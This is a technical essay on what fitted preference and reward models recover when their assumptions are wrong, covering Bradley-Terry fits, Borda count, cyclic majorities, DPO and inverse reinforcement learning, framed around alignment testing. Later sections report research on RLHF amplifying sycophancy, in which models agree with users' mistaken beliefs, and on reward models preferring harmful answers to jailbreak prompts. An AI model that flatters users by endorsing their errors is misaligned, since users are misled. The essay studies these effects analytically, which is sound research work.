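*Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Brown and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about linear regression. When the model is only an approximation, its slope depends on where the data fall, so a tester's choice of questions helps determine what the test measures. If the model is correct, every design leads to the same parameter, and the tester can choose whichever questions are easiest to ask or most informative.

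*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reports the same behaviour in a simulation with two sets of synthetic preferences, one that obeyed the Bradley-Terry model and one altered to violate it without moving the KL projection. The fitted rewards converged to the same target in both cases, so a tester who looked only at them could not have told the cases apart. On the data that obeyed the model, the average error in the predicted preferences fell from 6.9 percentage points with a sample of 128 to 2.8 points with 131,072. On the altered data, the error started at 10.2 points and remained larger, because part of it came from the model rather than the sample.

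The projection can also put options in the wrong order. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies people who compare answers with limited attention, so that many of their choices are close to coin flips. The fitted rewards are then approximately a least-squares fit to people's log-odds, with each pair weighted by how often the tester samples it. In the paper's example, answer A is best on careful reflection, but the fit assigns rewards of $\tfrac{8}{3}\varepsilon$ to A, $\tfrac{10}{3}\varepsilon$ to B and 0 to C, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number.

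These figures arise, for example, when the log-odds are $\varepsilon$ for A over B, $\varepsilon$ for A over C and $5\varepsilon$ for B over C. A narrowly beats both B and C, but the fit gives B a high reward because B beats C by a much larger margin. If the tester never compared B with C, the fit would put A first.

All of this assumes that the tester fixes the design in advance. If each question depends on earlier answers, there may be no single limit. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, 2025) studies Thompson sampling, an algorithm that draws a parameter from its current posterior, takes the best action under that parameter, and updates on the reward it receives. In one simulation, the algorithm assumed a reward with a single smooth peak, but the true reward had a dip where the peak should have been. The most probable parameter values did not settle on one point.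 Dai proves that the posterior still concentrates on a set of pseudo-true values, but the average loss per round need not shrink to zero. An alignment test that chooses its questions adaptively could have the same problem, because the fitted reward and the design would affect each other.

### Error bars around the pseudo-true value

With a finite sample, the estimate $\hat\theta$ will miss $\theta^*$ by some amount, and a wrong model also affects the formula for that amount. At $\hat\theta$, the slope of the log-likelihood is zero. Approximating the slope by a straight line near $\theta^*$ shows that $\hat\theta - \theta^*$ is roughly the random slope at $\theta^*$ divided by the curvature there. For $n$ independent comparisons this gives

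$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\frac{V}{J^2},$$

where $V$ is the variance of one comparison's contribution to the slope and $J$ is the average curvature. With several parameters, the formula becomes $J^{-1}VJ^{-1}/n$, with matrices in place of numbers. Geyer (2003), in *5601 Notes*, explains the usual name, the sandwich estimator: $V$ is the ham between two slices of $J^{-1}$.

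When the model is correct, $V$ equals $J$ and the formula collapses to the textbook variance, $1/(nJ)$. A wrong model breaks that equality. For the Bradley-Terry model with a single weight, writing $q_k$ for the fitted probability $\sigma(\theta^* d_k)$,

$$J = \sum_k \rho_k d_k^2\, q_k(1-q_k), \qquad V = \sum_k \rho_k d_k^2\,\big[p_k(1-p_k) + (p_k-q_k)^2\big].$$

The term $p_k(1-p_k)$ is the noise in people's choices, and $(p_k - q_k)^2$ comes from the random draw of pairs. The slope of a straight line fitted to a curve depends on which points are sampled, so the estimate would vary from one sample to the next even if people always answered the same way. Buja and colleagues show that this variation shrinks at the same rate as ordinary noise, so a larger sample does not make it negligible by comparison.

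The correction can be large. In one example, Buja and colleagues used linear regression to relate the number of homeless people in each of 505 Los Angeles census tracts to the tract's features. The standard error for the share of industrial buildings was 0.32 by the textbook formula and 0.59 by the sandwich formula, which cut the t-statistic from 2.8 to 1.5. For median income, the standard error fell from 0.19 to 0.11. The correction matters for certificates because a test's stated size depends on the standard error. White points out that the standard tests are invalid under a wrong model and offers replacements that use the corrected variance.

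In the caution example, however, the correction barely changes the standard error. For the levels 0, 0.5 and 1, $J$ and $V$ are both about 0.105, so with 10,000 comparisons either formula gives a standard error of 0.031 and a 95% interval from 0.93 to 1.05. For the levels 1, 1.5 and 2, the interval runs from −1.05 to −0.93. Each interval correctly reflects the uncertainty about its own pseudo-true value, but neither shows that people's reward peaks at a caution of 1.

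In *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2009), the statistician David Freedman objected to using the sandwich as a remedy for a wrong model. If the model is nearly right, the textbook standard errors are nearly right too, so the correction is unlikely to help much. If the model is badly wrong, the correction may fix the variance, but the parameter is probably meaningless except as a description of the data. I think this is a bit too dismissive, because a tester who reports an interval should at least report one that covers some quantity at the stated rate. But Freedman is right that the sandwich does not correct bias.

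### Different estimators, different limits

Statisticians usually choose between estimators by their precision. If the model is correct, several methods converge to the same parameter, and the best method needs the least data to get close to it. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (Andrews, Chen and Tecchio, 2026) argues that this reasoning fails when the model is wrong, because each method then converges to its own limit. Choosing an estimator therefore also means choosing what to estimate.

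In the caution example, suppose people are more decisive, with all their rewards four times as large. Their log-odds for the three pairs from 0, 0.5 and 1 are then 3, 1 and 4. One tester uses maximum likelihood. Another converts the observed shares into log-odds and fits a line through the origin by least squares. Maximum likelihood converges to 3.51 and least squares to 4.00, although both would converge to the true weight if the reward were $\theta x$. They differ because least squares penalizes a given error in log-odds equally wherever it occurs, while maximum likelihood penalizes it less when the log-odds are large, since moving from 3 to 4 only raises the probability from 95% to 98%.

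Here the two testers would at least agree that people want more caution. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case in which they would disagree about the sign of the preference. The paper studies language models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and its analysis depends on whether people's preferences favour one group of responses over another. Responses $a$ and $b$ form one group, and $c$ and $d$ form the other. People prefer $b$ to $d$ 98% of the time, but in every other comparison between the groups they lean towards $c$ or $d$.

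Suppose the tester weights each pair by how often the base model produces both responses. The average log-odds across the groups is then about +0.32 in favour of $a$ and $b$, because of the lopsided comparison of $b$ with $d$, but the Bradley-Terry fit gives $a$ and $b$ an average reward about 0.07 lower than that of $c$ and $d$. If the Bradley-Terry model were correct, the two figures would be identical. The example is artificial, and no set of rewards could produce the preferences among its four responses, but it shows that the answer to "which group do people prefer?" may depend on the method.

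Training methods can differ for the same reason. RLHF fits a reward model and then optimises a policy against it, whereas direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy directly to the comparisons. When the models are correct, both methods have the same target policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) bounds the loss from each method separately when the models are wrong. For RLHF, if the policy is flexible enough to follow the reward model, the loss is at most the reward model's largest error in the difference between any two answers' rewards. In the original caution example, a system optimised for the weight of +0.99 would choose a caution of 2. People would get 1 unit less reward than from the best answer, while the bound is 2.24. The bound is loose, but it depends on the worst error over all possible answers, not the average error over the test.

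Economists seem to accept in practice that their models are wrong. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio reviewed 36 papers in the *American Economic Review* from 2020 to 2024 that fitted models by matching moments, which are averages that the model predicts. Of these, 22 had more moments than free parameters, so the researchers had to decide how much weight to give each moment. Fourteen of the 22 reported no results with the weights that would give the most precise estimates if the model were correct. Some researchers explicitly chose weights to match the features of the data they cared about most.

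That is sensible if a wrong model has to get something right, but it also lets researchers pick the weights that produce the answer they want. An alignment tester has the same freedom, and a tester who is also the developer has a commercial interest in the result. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio recommend that researchers explain their choice of estimator and report the J-statistic, which bounds how far changing the weights could move the estimate.

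### A model that fits and is still wrong

So far the tester could, in principle, see the misfit. Suppose instead that the tester uses only two levels of caution, 0 and 1. People prefer 1 with probability 0.731, and a weight of 1 reproduces this exactly. The tester then uses the weight to predict that an answer with a caution of 2 is worth 2, but to people it is worth 0.

This is econometric misspecification without statistical misspecification, a distinction Kaido takes from Andrews, Chen and Tecchio. Let $\theta$ be the quantity the researcher wants to know and $P$ the distribution of the observable data. A model is statistically misspecified if its assumptions rule out the actual $P$ for every value of $\theta$, and econometrically misspecified if they rule out the true pair $(\theta, P)$. With two levels of caution, the tester's model pairs the right $P$ with the wrong $\theta$.

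These definitions only make sense if $\theta$ has a true value outside the model. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio say that a counterfactual outcome or the effect of a policy usually does, while a preference parameter tied to a particular formula does not. The difference in reward between a caution of 2 and a caution of 1 has a true value of −1, but the weight on caution has none because people's reward is not a straight line. A tester who wants to know whether an estimate is right should therefore ask about rewards or choices, and use the weight to find the answer.

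### When to act on the pseudo-true value

A tester who knows that the model is wrong might still use the pseudo-true value as the best available guess. Econometricians have long worried about this. White warns that the limit "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest". Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, ask what a decision-maker would have to believe for the guess to be reasonable. Their paper is about economics and does not discuss alignment tests, but the argument also applies to them.

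They remove sampling error altogether, so the decision-maker knows every choice probability exactly and is uncertain only about how wrong the model is. In their logit example, the researcher knows the probability of a yes-or-no outcome at several values of $x$ and wants its log-odds at two values where nobody has observed it. The model assumes that the log-odds lie on a straight line. Let $Y$ be the list of known log-odds and $X\theta$ the list that the line would imply if the two unknown log-odds were $\theta$. At the true $\theta$, the misspecification is

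$$\eta = Y - X\theta.$$

Without some restriction on $\eta$, any $\theta$ is compatible with any $Y$, so the data don't constrain $\theta$. The pseudo-true value is the $\theta$ that makes $\eta$ as small as possible.

The caution example fits this set-up if people compare each answer with a stock reply whose reward is 0. At caution levels 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the log-odds of preferring the answer are 0.75, 1 and 0.75. The tester wants to know the log-odds at caution levels 0 and 2. The best-fitting line, with equal weights, is flat at 0.83, so the tester predicts 0.83 at both levels, but the true value at both is 0.

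Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson split the misspecification into a part that shows up as misfit and a part that shifts the line without affecting the fit. The line misses the three known points by 0.08, 0.17 and 0.08. The squares of these errors add up to 0.04, compared with 2.13 for the full misspecification $\eta$. The misfit therefore accounts for only 2% of the total, and the other 98% shifts the line and makes its predictions wrong.

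A Bayesian decision-maker starts with a prior, a distribution of beliefs held before seeing the data, about both $\theta$ and $\eta$. The paper concentrates on priors under which the model is right on average and errors of a given size are equally likely in every direction, after allowing for the weights. It proves that beliefs about $\theta$ concentrate on the pseudo-true value if, in addition, the expected size of the error shrinks towards zero and the prior has thin tails, meaning that it treats very large errors as extremely unlikely. This happens even when the data show that the model is badly wrong. Such a decision-maker concludes that the total error is hardly any larger than the visible misfit.

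The result is sensitive to small changes in the decision-maker's beliefs about the errors. Suppose the decision-maker has no prior opinion about $\theta$ and thinks that the errors in the log-odds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01. Given the three points above, the 95% interval for the log-odds at a caution of 2 is 0.80 to 0.86. Now suppose the decision-maker allows a 1% chance that the standard deviation is 1 instead. The visible misfit is 20 times larger than expected with a standard deviation of 0.01, so nearly all the probability moves to a standard deviation of 1. The interval becomes −2.2 to 3.8, which includes the true value but is too wide to be of much use.

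Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson prove this in general. If there is any visible misfit, mixing in any amount, however small, of a prior that allows errors of every size prevents the concentration. A heavy-tailed prior can also prevent it without mixing. With a t-distributed prior, for example, the uncertainty about $\theta$ never disappears and grows with the visible misfit. The paper also derives intervals that widen as this misfit grows.

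Concentration survives the mixing when there is no visible misfit. I don't find this very reassuring for an alignment test, because it assumes that errors are equally likely in every direction. A tester who suspects that people get tired of warnings already expects the reward to bend downwards, so for that tester the straight line is wrong on average, and a good fit over a narrow range is no reason to trust it outside that range.

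The theorem covers models that are linear in their parameters and fitted by weighted least squares, so it applies exactly to a least-squares fit of the log-odds. It applies only approximately to maximum likelihood, and only when the misfit is small. The paper presents the priors it studies as the natural ones for people who use these methods, but a tester with specific knowledge about the errors could do better by using it. Still, the theorem shows how strong a belief someone needs to treat the pseudo-true value as the truth, and I doubt that many testers hold such a belief about human preferences.

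### Declaring the approximation

A tester can use the pseudo-true value more modestly by making the approximation itself the target. Buja and colleagues define a regression slope as the slope of the best linear approximation to the data, whether or not the underlying relationship is linear. This slope exists for nearly any distribution, and the sandwich estimator gives valid error bars for it. The estimate is not biased, because the tester claims to estimate only the approximation.

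Such a target can have a useful meaning. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio cite a result by Yitzhaki that a least-squares slope is a weighted average of the true curve's slopes, with no negative weights. In the caution example, the true slope falls steadily from 2 at no caution to 0 at a caution of 1, and the least-squares slope fitted to the three lower levels is exactly 1. So it is correct to say that, in this range, an extra unit of caution adds about one unit of reward. If the chatbot only gives answers in that range, a developer who adds caution on this basis will please people.

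*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) takes this approach to ranking language models by how often people prefer their answers. The paper defines each language model's score through the least-squares projection of the preference log-odds onto the Bradley-Terry model, after averaging over which answer people see first. The definition works for any set of preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, including cyclical preferences. It gives every pair of language models equal weight, so the target does not change if a leaderboard collects more comparisons between popular ones. The tester still has to choose the weights, but others can inspect that choice.

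I find this defence convincing for leaderboards, where the score only needs to summarise who tends to beat whom. It is harder to apply to an alignment test. People who rely on a certificate want to know how the system will behave in use, so the declared target is only helpful if the test design resembles the situations the system will face. The target also has to match the decision being made. The average slope between 0 and 1 supports adding caution within that range, but the developer cannot use it to decide where to stop.

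## What fitted preference models recover when people disagree or choose differently than assumed

In the caution example, everyone had the same reward and chose by the logistic rule, and the tester was wrong only about the reward's shape. Real raters disagree, and nobody knows their choice rule. Developers usually fit the Bradley-Terry model anyway, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) still teaches reward learning with it. The fitted model gives every answer a number whether or not its assumptions hold, so a tester needs to know what that number measures when they don't.

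### Win rates instead of average rewards

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to give lower scores to answers that include this information, even though it only slightly bothers the majority and is very valuable to everyone else.

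Their main theorem says what the fit does with such a mixed population. If the tester compares all pairs equally often and every answer has its own free reward, the fitted rewards rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. The proof is short. As the previous section showed, each answer's predicted total of wins must match its actual total, so the average win rate of answer $i$ among $n$ answers is

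$$B_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

If $i$ has a higher fitted reward than $k$, then $i$ has a higher predicted win rate than $k$ against every other answer, and is predicted to beat $k$ more than half the time. So $B_i$ is larger than $B_k$. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying identity to the mathematician Zermelo. They show that the result holds for any distribution of answers, as long as the tester draws both answers in a pair independently from it. Opponents that are drawn more often then count for more.

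The three responses to the question about a drug dose show how this can differ from average reward. Suppose 60% of people want the full answer, while the other 40% find it alarming and prefer the short answer or even a refusal. Everyone always picks the response they value more.

| | Full | Short | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward to the 60% | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward to the 40% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average reward | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
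| Average win rate | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Fitted reward | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

The full answer has more than twice the average reward of the short one, and it beats each alternative by 60 to 40. The short answer still gets the highest fitted reward because it beats the refusal every time. The fitted order is therefore wrong even though the majority prefers the response with the higher average reward in all three pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist, so checking that majorities agree with average reward is not enough to show that the fitted order is correct.

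Borda count depends only on where each answer stands in each person's ranking, so the 5 in the table counts only as a first place. If the 60% valued the full answer at 2, its average would fall to 1.2 and the short answer would be best on average, but every comparison would have the same result. No method could rank the answers correctly in both cases from these data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average rewards from comparisons alone.

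People who choose by the logistic rule reveal something about how strongly they feel, but not enough to reliably identify the best answer. Halpern and colleagues report bounds for this case, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a parameter $\eta$ for how decisively people choose. When $\eta$ is large, the best answer's average reward can be about $\eta$ times the Borda winner's. The ratio may be larger, but it is at most a constant multiple of $\eta^2$. Any method that uses one comparison per person loses a factor of about $\eta/2$ in the worst case, so much of the loss comes from the data. Under some conditions on how preferences vary, asking each person for two comparisons identifies the whole distribution of preferences.

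Borda count also has some known weaknesses as a voting rule:

- It rewards strategic answers. If the 60% falsely said that they preferred a refusal to the short answer, the short answer's win rate would drop to 40% and the full answer would come first.
- It is sensitive to near-duplicates. Suppose the tester includes four rewordings of the short answer, and people choose among them at random. Each rewording then has a win rate of 58%, and the full answer comes first with 60%, although nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide what counts as close.
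- It can change with the preprocessing. Some developers replace the votes on each pair with a single majority label before fitting. The fit then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which puts the full answer first.

Average win rate can still be a reasonable standard, because it favours answers that most people find acceptable. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But a tester who reports the fitted reward as "how much people want this answer" misdescribes it.

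The experiments support the theorem in cases where the researchers know the options' true values. In one simulation, each option was a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth $a$ to everyone, and options from 0.8 upwards were worth either $2a$ or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. The options from 0.8 upwards were therefore worth the most on average. But the fitted rewards closely followed Borda count, which ranks those options level with ones worth only 0.35 to 0.45.

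A second experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful response 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on the harmlessness data and 25.1% for the model trained on both. This shows that hidden context matters in practice. It doesn't show that Borda count explains the 25.1%, because most ways of averaging two objectives would give a figure between the other two.

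The paper's own method estimates a spread of possible rewards for each answer. Scoring answers by the bottom 1% of that spread cut the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% in one version and from 30.5% to 20.3% in another, and lowered helpfulness accuracy by no more than two points.

### Consistent people with cyclic majorities

The cycles in the first section arose because a different attribute decided each comparison. Majority preferences can also form a cycle, called a Condorcet cycle, even when every individual is consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

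*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* uses these proportions to show why no reward fits. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds around a cycle must add up to zero, because $(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$. To match these proportions, each term would have to be $\log 2$, which makes the sum about 2.08. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. A tester would conclude that people are indifferent, even though every pair has a two-to-one majority.

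Leaving out some comparisons hides the problem. If the tester never compares C with A, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly and ranks A first. It predicts that A would beat C 80% of the time, when C would actually win two times out of three.

The paper splits the loss from a misfit into two parts. The first comes from answers that the features cannot tell apart, which must then share a reward. The second comes from preferences that no single reward can produce. Giving the reward model richer features, a natural response to misfit, shrinks the first part but can enlarge the second, because richer features separate answers that belong to a cycle. The paper reports this pattern in ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers. The pattern does not show how common cycles are, because the second part also includes transitive preferences whose log-odds do not add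 up.

The paper also reports that the total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. The fitting procedure probably explains this. If the richer features include all the information in the poorer ones, any reward model built on the poorer features can also be built on the richer ones, so adding features cannot increase the loss of an exact fit with unlimited data. Richer features still cannot remove the loss that comes from the cycle.

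A reward model with restricted features can rank one option above another that everyone prefers, a failure that Borda count rules out. Suppose everyone prefers a caution level of 1 to 1.5, prefers both to 0, and always chooses accordingly. If the tester fits the reward $\theta x$, where $x$ is the caution level, to all three pairs, the two comparisons with 0 outweigh the third and $\theta$ comes out at about +1.5. The fitted reward therefore ranks 1.5 above 1. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that linear rewards can fail in this way under a broad family of loss functions, so replacing the logistic loss with another from that family does not guarantee a fix.

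Some researchers avoid using a single reward. Nash learning from human feedback looks for the policy whose answers do best against the strongest opposing policy, judged directly by people's pairwise preferences. For one question with a fixed list of answers, the resulting policy gives each answer in the three-way cycle a probability of one third. On the drug question, it always gives the full answer, which a majority prefers to each alternative.

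### When a reward is a log density ratio

Many preference datasets are built without a person choosing between two answers. For example, a developer may take the preferred answers from a strong model and the rejected ones from a weak model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* starts from such data without assuming an underlying reward function.

Let $P(y, y')$ be the probability that the dataset contains a comparison in which $y$ is the preferred answer and $y'$ the rejected one, for a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model can match the preferences exactly if and only if there is a positive function $h$ such that

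$$\frac{P(y, y')}{P(y', y)} = \frac{h(y)}{h(y')}$$

for every pair that occurs. One way to guarantee this is to draw the preferred answer from a distribution $p_+$ and the rejected one from $p_-$, independently of each other once the prompt is fixed. The reward is then

$$r(y) = \log\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)},$$

the log density ratio, up to a constant for each prompt.

Suppose the strong model warns about overdoses in 80% of its answers and the weak model in 40%. Then only the preferred answer has a warning in 48% of pairs (0.8 × 0.6), and only the rejected answer has one in 8% (0.2 × 0.4). The odds are six to one in favour of the warning, so an answer with a warning gets a reward that is higher by $\log 6$, or 1.79. The density ratio gives the same difference, since $\log(0.8/0.4) - \log(0.2/0.6) = 1.79$.

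The same arithmetic would apply if the strong model opened more of its answers with "Certainly". The reward measures what distinguishes the two sources, whether or not anyone wants it. A tester could find that the Bradley-Terry model fits such data perfectly and still learn nothing about people's preferences.

For an auditor who wants to know what a model learned in training, this can be an advantage. The Alignment Auditor treated a detoxified model's completions as preferred to those of the base model. In theory, RLHF with a penalty for moving away from the base model produces the policy

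$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training follows the reward. The log density ratio between the two models is then $\beta r(y)$ plus a constant, so the audit would recover the training reward up to scale. That requires training to have reached this optimum and the auditor's features to be rich enough.

Interpreting the reward as a log density ratio depends on the preferred and rejected answers being independent. Suppose every comparison pairs an answer that has a warning with one that doesn't, and people choose the one with the warning six times out of seven. The reward difference is again $\log 6$. But warnings now appear in six-sevenths of the preferred answers and one-seventh of the rejected ones, so the log density ratio differs by $\log 36$, twice as much. The Bradley-Terry model is correct here, but its reward is no longer the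 log density ratio. The paper proves a partial converse, that whenever the model is correct, some independent pair of distributions would produce the same preferences. It also warns that the model may be wrong when developers create the preferred answer by editing the rejected one.

The paper also studies how much data a fit needs when the model is correct. It needs less when differences in reward are large and the set of comparisons connects the answers the tester cares about. In a test on four public datasets, reward models trained on 10,000 pairs each were right about 74% to 82% of the time on a common test set. The best results came from the dataset with both large reward differences and fairly high connectivity. This evidence is modest because it covers only four datasets, the best one came from the same source as the test questions, and the labels counted as correct came from another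 reward model.

### A reversed sign

Testers often ask whether people prefer one group of answers to another, such as answers that agree with a user's mistake to answers that correct it. The four-answer counterexample in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* concerns this question. In it, the average log-odds and the fitted reward have opposite signs. Answers $a$ and $b$ agree with the user's mistake, and $c$ and $d$ correct it. The base model produces $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ with probabilities of 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%, which determine how often each pair appears.

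| Pair | Share of mixed comparisons | Agreeing answer wins | Log-odds | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $c$ | 12.5% | 41.4% | −0.35 | 40% |
| $a$ and $d$ | 4.2% | 12.6% | −1.94 | 50% |
| $b$ and $c$ | 62.5% | 35.6% | −0.59 | 47% |
| $b$ and $d$ | 20.8% | 98.0% | +3.89 | 58% |

Weighted by these shares, the log-odds average +0.32 in favour of agreement, but agreeing answers get the lower average reward. The fitted rewards are −0.27 for $a$, 0.02 for $b$, 0.15 for $c$ and −0.28 for $d$. No reward fits because the preferences form a cycle: $b$ beats $d$, $d$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $b$. The within-group comparison between $d$ and $c$, which $d$ wins 94% of the time, completes the cycle.

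The average log-odds is a fragile summary, so its disagreement with the fit is weak evidence that the fit gets people's preferences wrong. Agreeing answers win only 48% of the mixed comparisons, and if $b$ beat $d$ 90% of the time instead of 98%, the average log-odds would be slightly negative too. The fitted order, $c$, $b$, $a$, $d$, is the order of the weighted win rates, as the Borda result requires. The fit and the average log-odds average the comparisons in different ways, and they can disagree only because the model is wrong.

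Even when the model is correct, win rate and average reward can favor different answers. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but their average reward is about 0.1 lower than the correction's because the rare bad answer has a very low reward.

The sign of the average reward gap matters because weak optimisation moves the system toward the kind of answer with the higher average reward. In one experiment, researchers took prompts containing a user's false belief from an existing dataset, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy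 rose on these prompts and fell on the rest, as the gap predicted. The experiment used only the reward models' scores, so it does not measure how often the gap has the opposite sign from human comparisons.

### Direct preference optimisation as a misspecified estimator

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model, treats

$$r_\theta(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

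as the reward and applies the Bradley-Terry model to it. In this formula, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model, so a larger $\beta$ means a smaller change.

A policy that can assign any probability to any answer can express any reward, up to a constant. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it can express only some rewards. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO then finds the closest reward the policy can express, as measured by the divergence from the previous section, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. They assume that people share one reward and follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so all the error comes from the limits of the policy.

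Their example has three answers with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The base model chooses each with equal probability. Training can adjust only one parameter, $\theta$, which raises the first answer's log-probability relative to the third by $\theta$ and lowers the second's by the same amount. The model can therefore represent only rewards of the form $(\alpha, -\alpha, 0)$, where $\alpha = \beta\theta$.

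If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO matches the difference in their rewards and sets $\alpha$ to about 1. The second answer, which people like best, then gets the lowest reward. With $\beta = 10$, its probability falls from 33% to 30%, the first answer's rises to 37%, and the average reward drops from 1 to 0.97. Unlimited data would not help. If nearly all comparisons are between the first two answers, $\alpha$ is about −0.5, and if all three pairs are compared equally often, it is about −0.43. In both cases the policy moves in the right direction. The direction reverses once people compare the first and third answers more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs.

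RLHF with an accurate reward model would avoid the reversal even with the same one-parameter policy. The reward model would score the second answer above the first, and RLHF would then adjust the policy's parameter to raise the average reward to about 1.02. This advantage depends on the accuracy of the reward model, which may also have the wrong form.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which adds a free variable for each answer in the training data and a penalty that limits how these variables can change the result. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The gain fits their explanation, but the extra variables could also help by absorbing noisy labels, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

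### When the misfit is harmless

Siththaranjan and colleagues identify one case in which the fitted model ranks answers by their average reward. In this case, hidden context adds an independent random amount to each answer's reward, and all these amounts come from the same well-behaved distribution. Raters who misjudge each answer at random would satisfy this condition. The two groups in the drug example do not, because the full answer divides people far more than the other two answers do.

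For DPO, the misfit disappears if the policy can express the true reward. The number of comparisons for each pair then affects only the precision of the estimate. For the sycophancy question, the paper proves that the reward gap is guaranteed to be positive if the average log-odds exceeds $\varepsilon/[\delta(1-\delta)]$, where $\varepsilon$ is the model's average error on mixed pairs and all true and fitted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With probabilities between 40% and 60% and an average error of two percentage points, an average log-odds of 0.09 is enough. In the counterexample, the average error is 17 points and one probability is 98%, so the average log-odds would have to be nearly 9.

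Many uses of a reward model depend only on how it ranks answers. In the earlier example of three preferences of 70%, the fitted probabilities of 64%, 64% and 76% are all wrong, but they put the answers in the right order. A tester who picks the answer with the highest fitted reward would make the same choice with any other rewards that rank the answers the same way.

A certificate with a tolerance depends on the sizes of reward differences as well as the order of the answers. In that example, the fitted reward difference between the full and short answers is 0.58, but direct comparisons of the two imply 0.85. With a tolerance of 0.7, a chatbot that always gives the short answer would pass at 0.58 but fail at 0.85.

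## How errors in the model of behaviour become errors in the inferred reward

A tester can infer a reward from what people do over time instead of asking them to compare answers. This takes a behaviour model, a rule that turns a reward into a policy, so the tester has to assume how well people pursue their goals. For example, a driver on a slow road may like the scenery or may not know about the motorway. Nobody knows the true rule, and Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. Testers therefore need to know whether a nearly correct behaviour model gives a nearly correct reward.

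### Which errors a behaviour model tolerates

Most research uses one of three models. Under the optimality model, a person always takes a best action, which is what Brown and colleagues assume about robots. Under the Boltzmann model, a person is noisily rational and takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)},$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total expected reward from taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks better actions. The maximal causal entropy model adds a bonus for unpredictable behaviour to the reward that the person maximises.

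Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set up a framework for comparing these models. Let $f$ be the tester's behaviour model, $g$ the rule people actually follow, and $R^*$ the true reward. The tester observes the policy $g(R^*)$ and, with unlimited data, infers a reward $\hat{R}$ for which $f(\hat{R}) = g(R^*)$. The model $f$ is robust to $g$ if $\hat{R}$ is always close enough to $R^*$. In the 2023 paper, "close enough" means that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

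The optimality model fails the stricter standard even when it is correct, because two rewards can agree on the best policy but rank the other policies differently. It meets the weaker standard when people take each optimal action some of the time and never take any other, but then it tolerates no error. The tester assumes that the actions people take are the optimal ones, so any change in which actions they take changes the inferred optimal policies. If a driver takes the worse road out of habit, the tester has to conclude that the driver prefers it.

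The Boltzmann model does better. Skalse and Abate prove that the tester still recovers the right optimal policies as long as people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Suppose three roads are worth 3, 2 and 0 to a driver, who takes them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. A tester who assumes $\beta = 1$ correctly infers that the first road is best, but also infers that the third is worth 1.1 more than the second, when it is actually worth 2 less.

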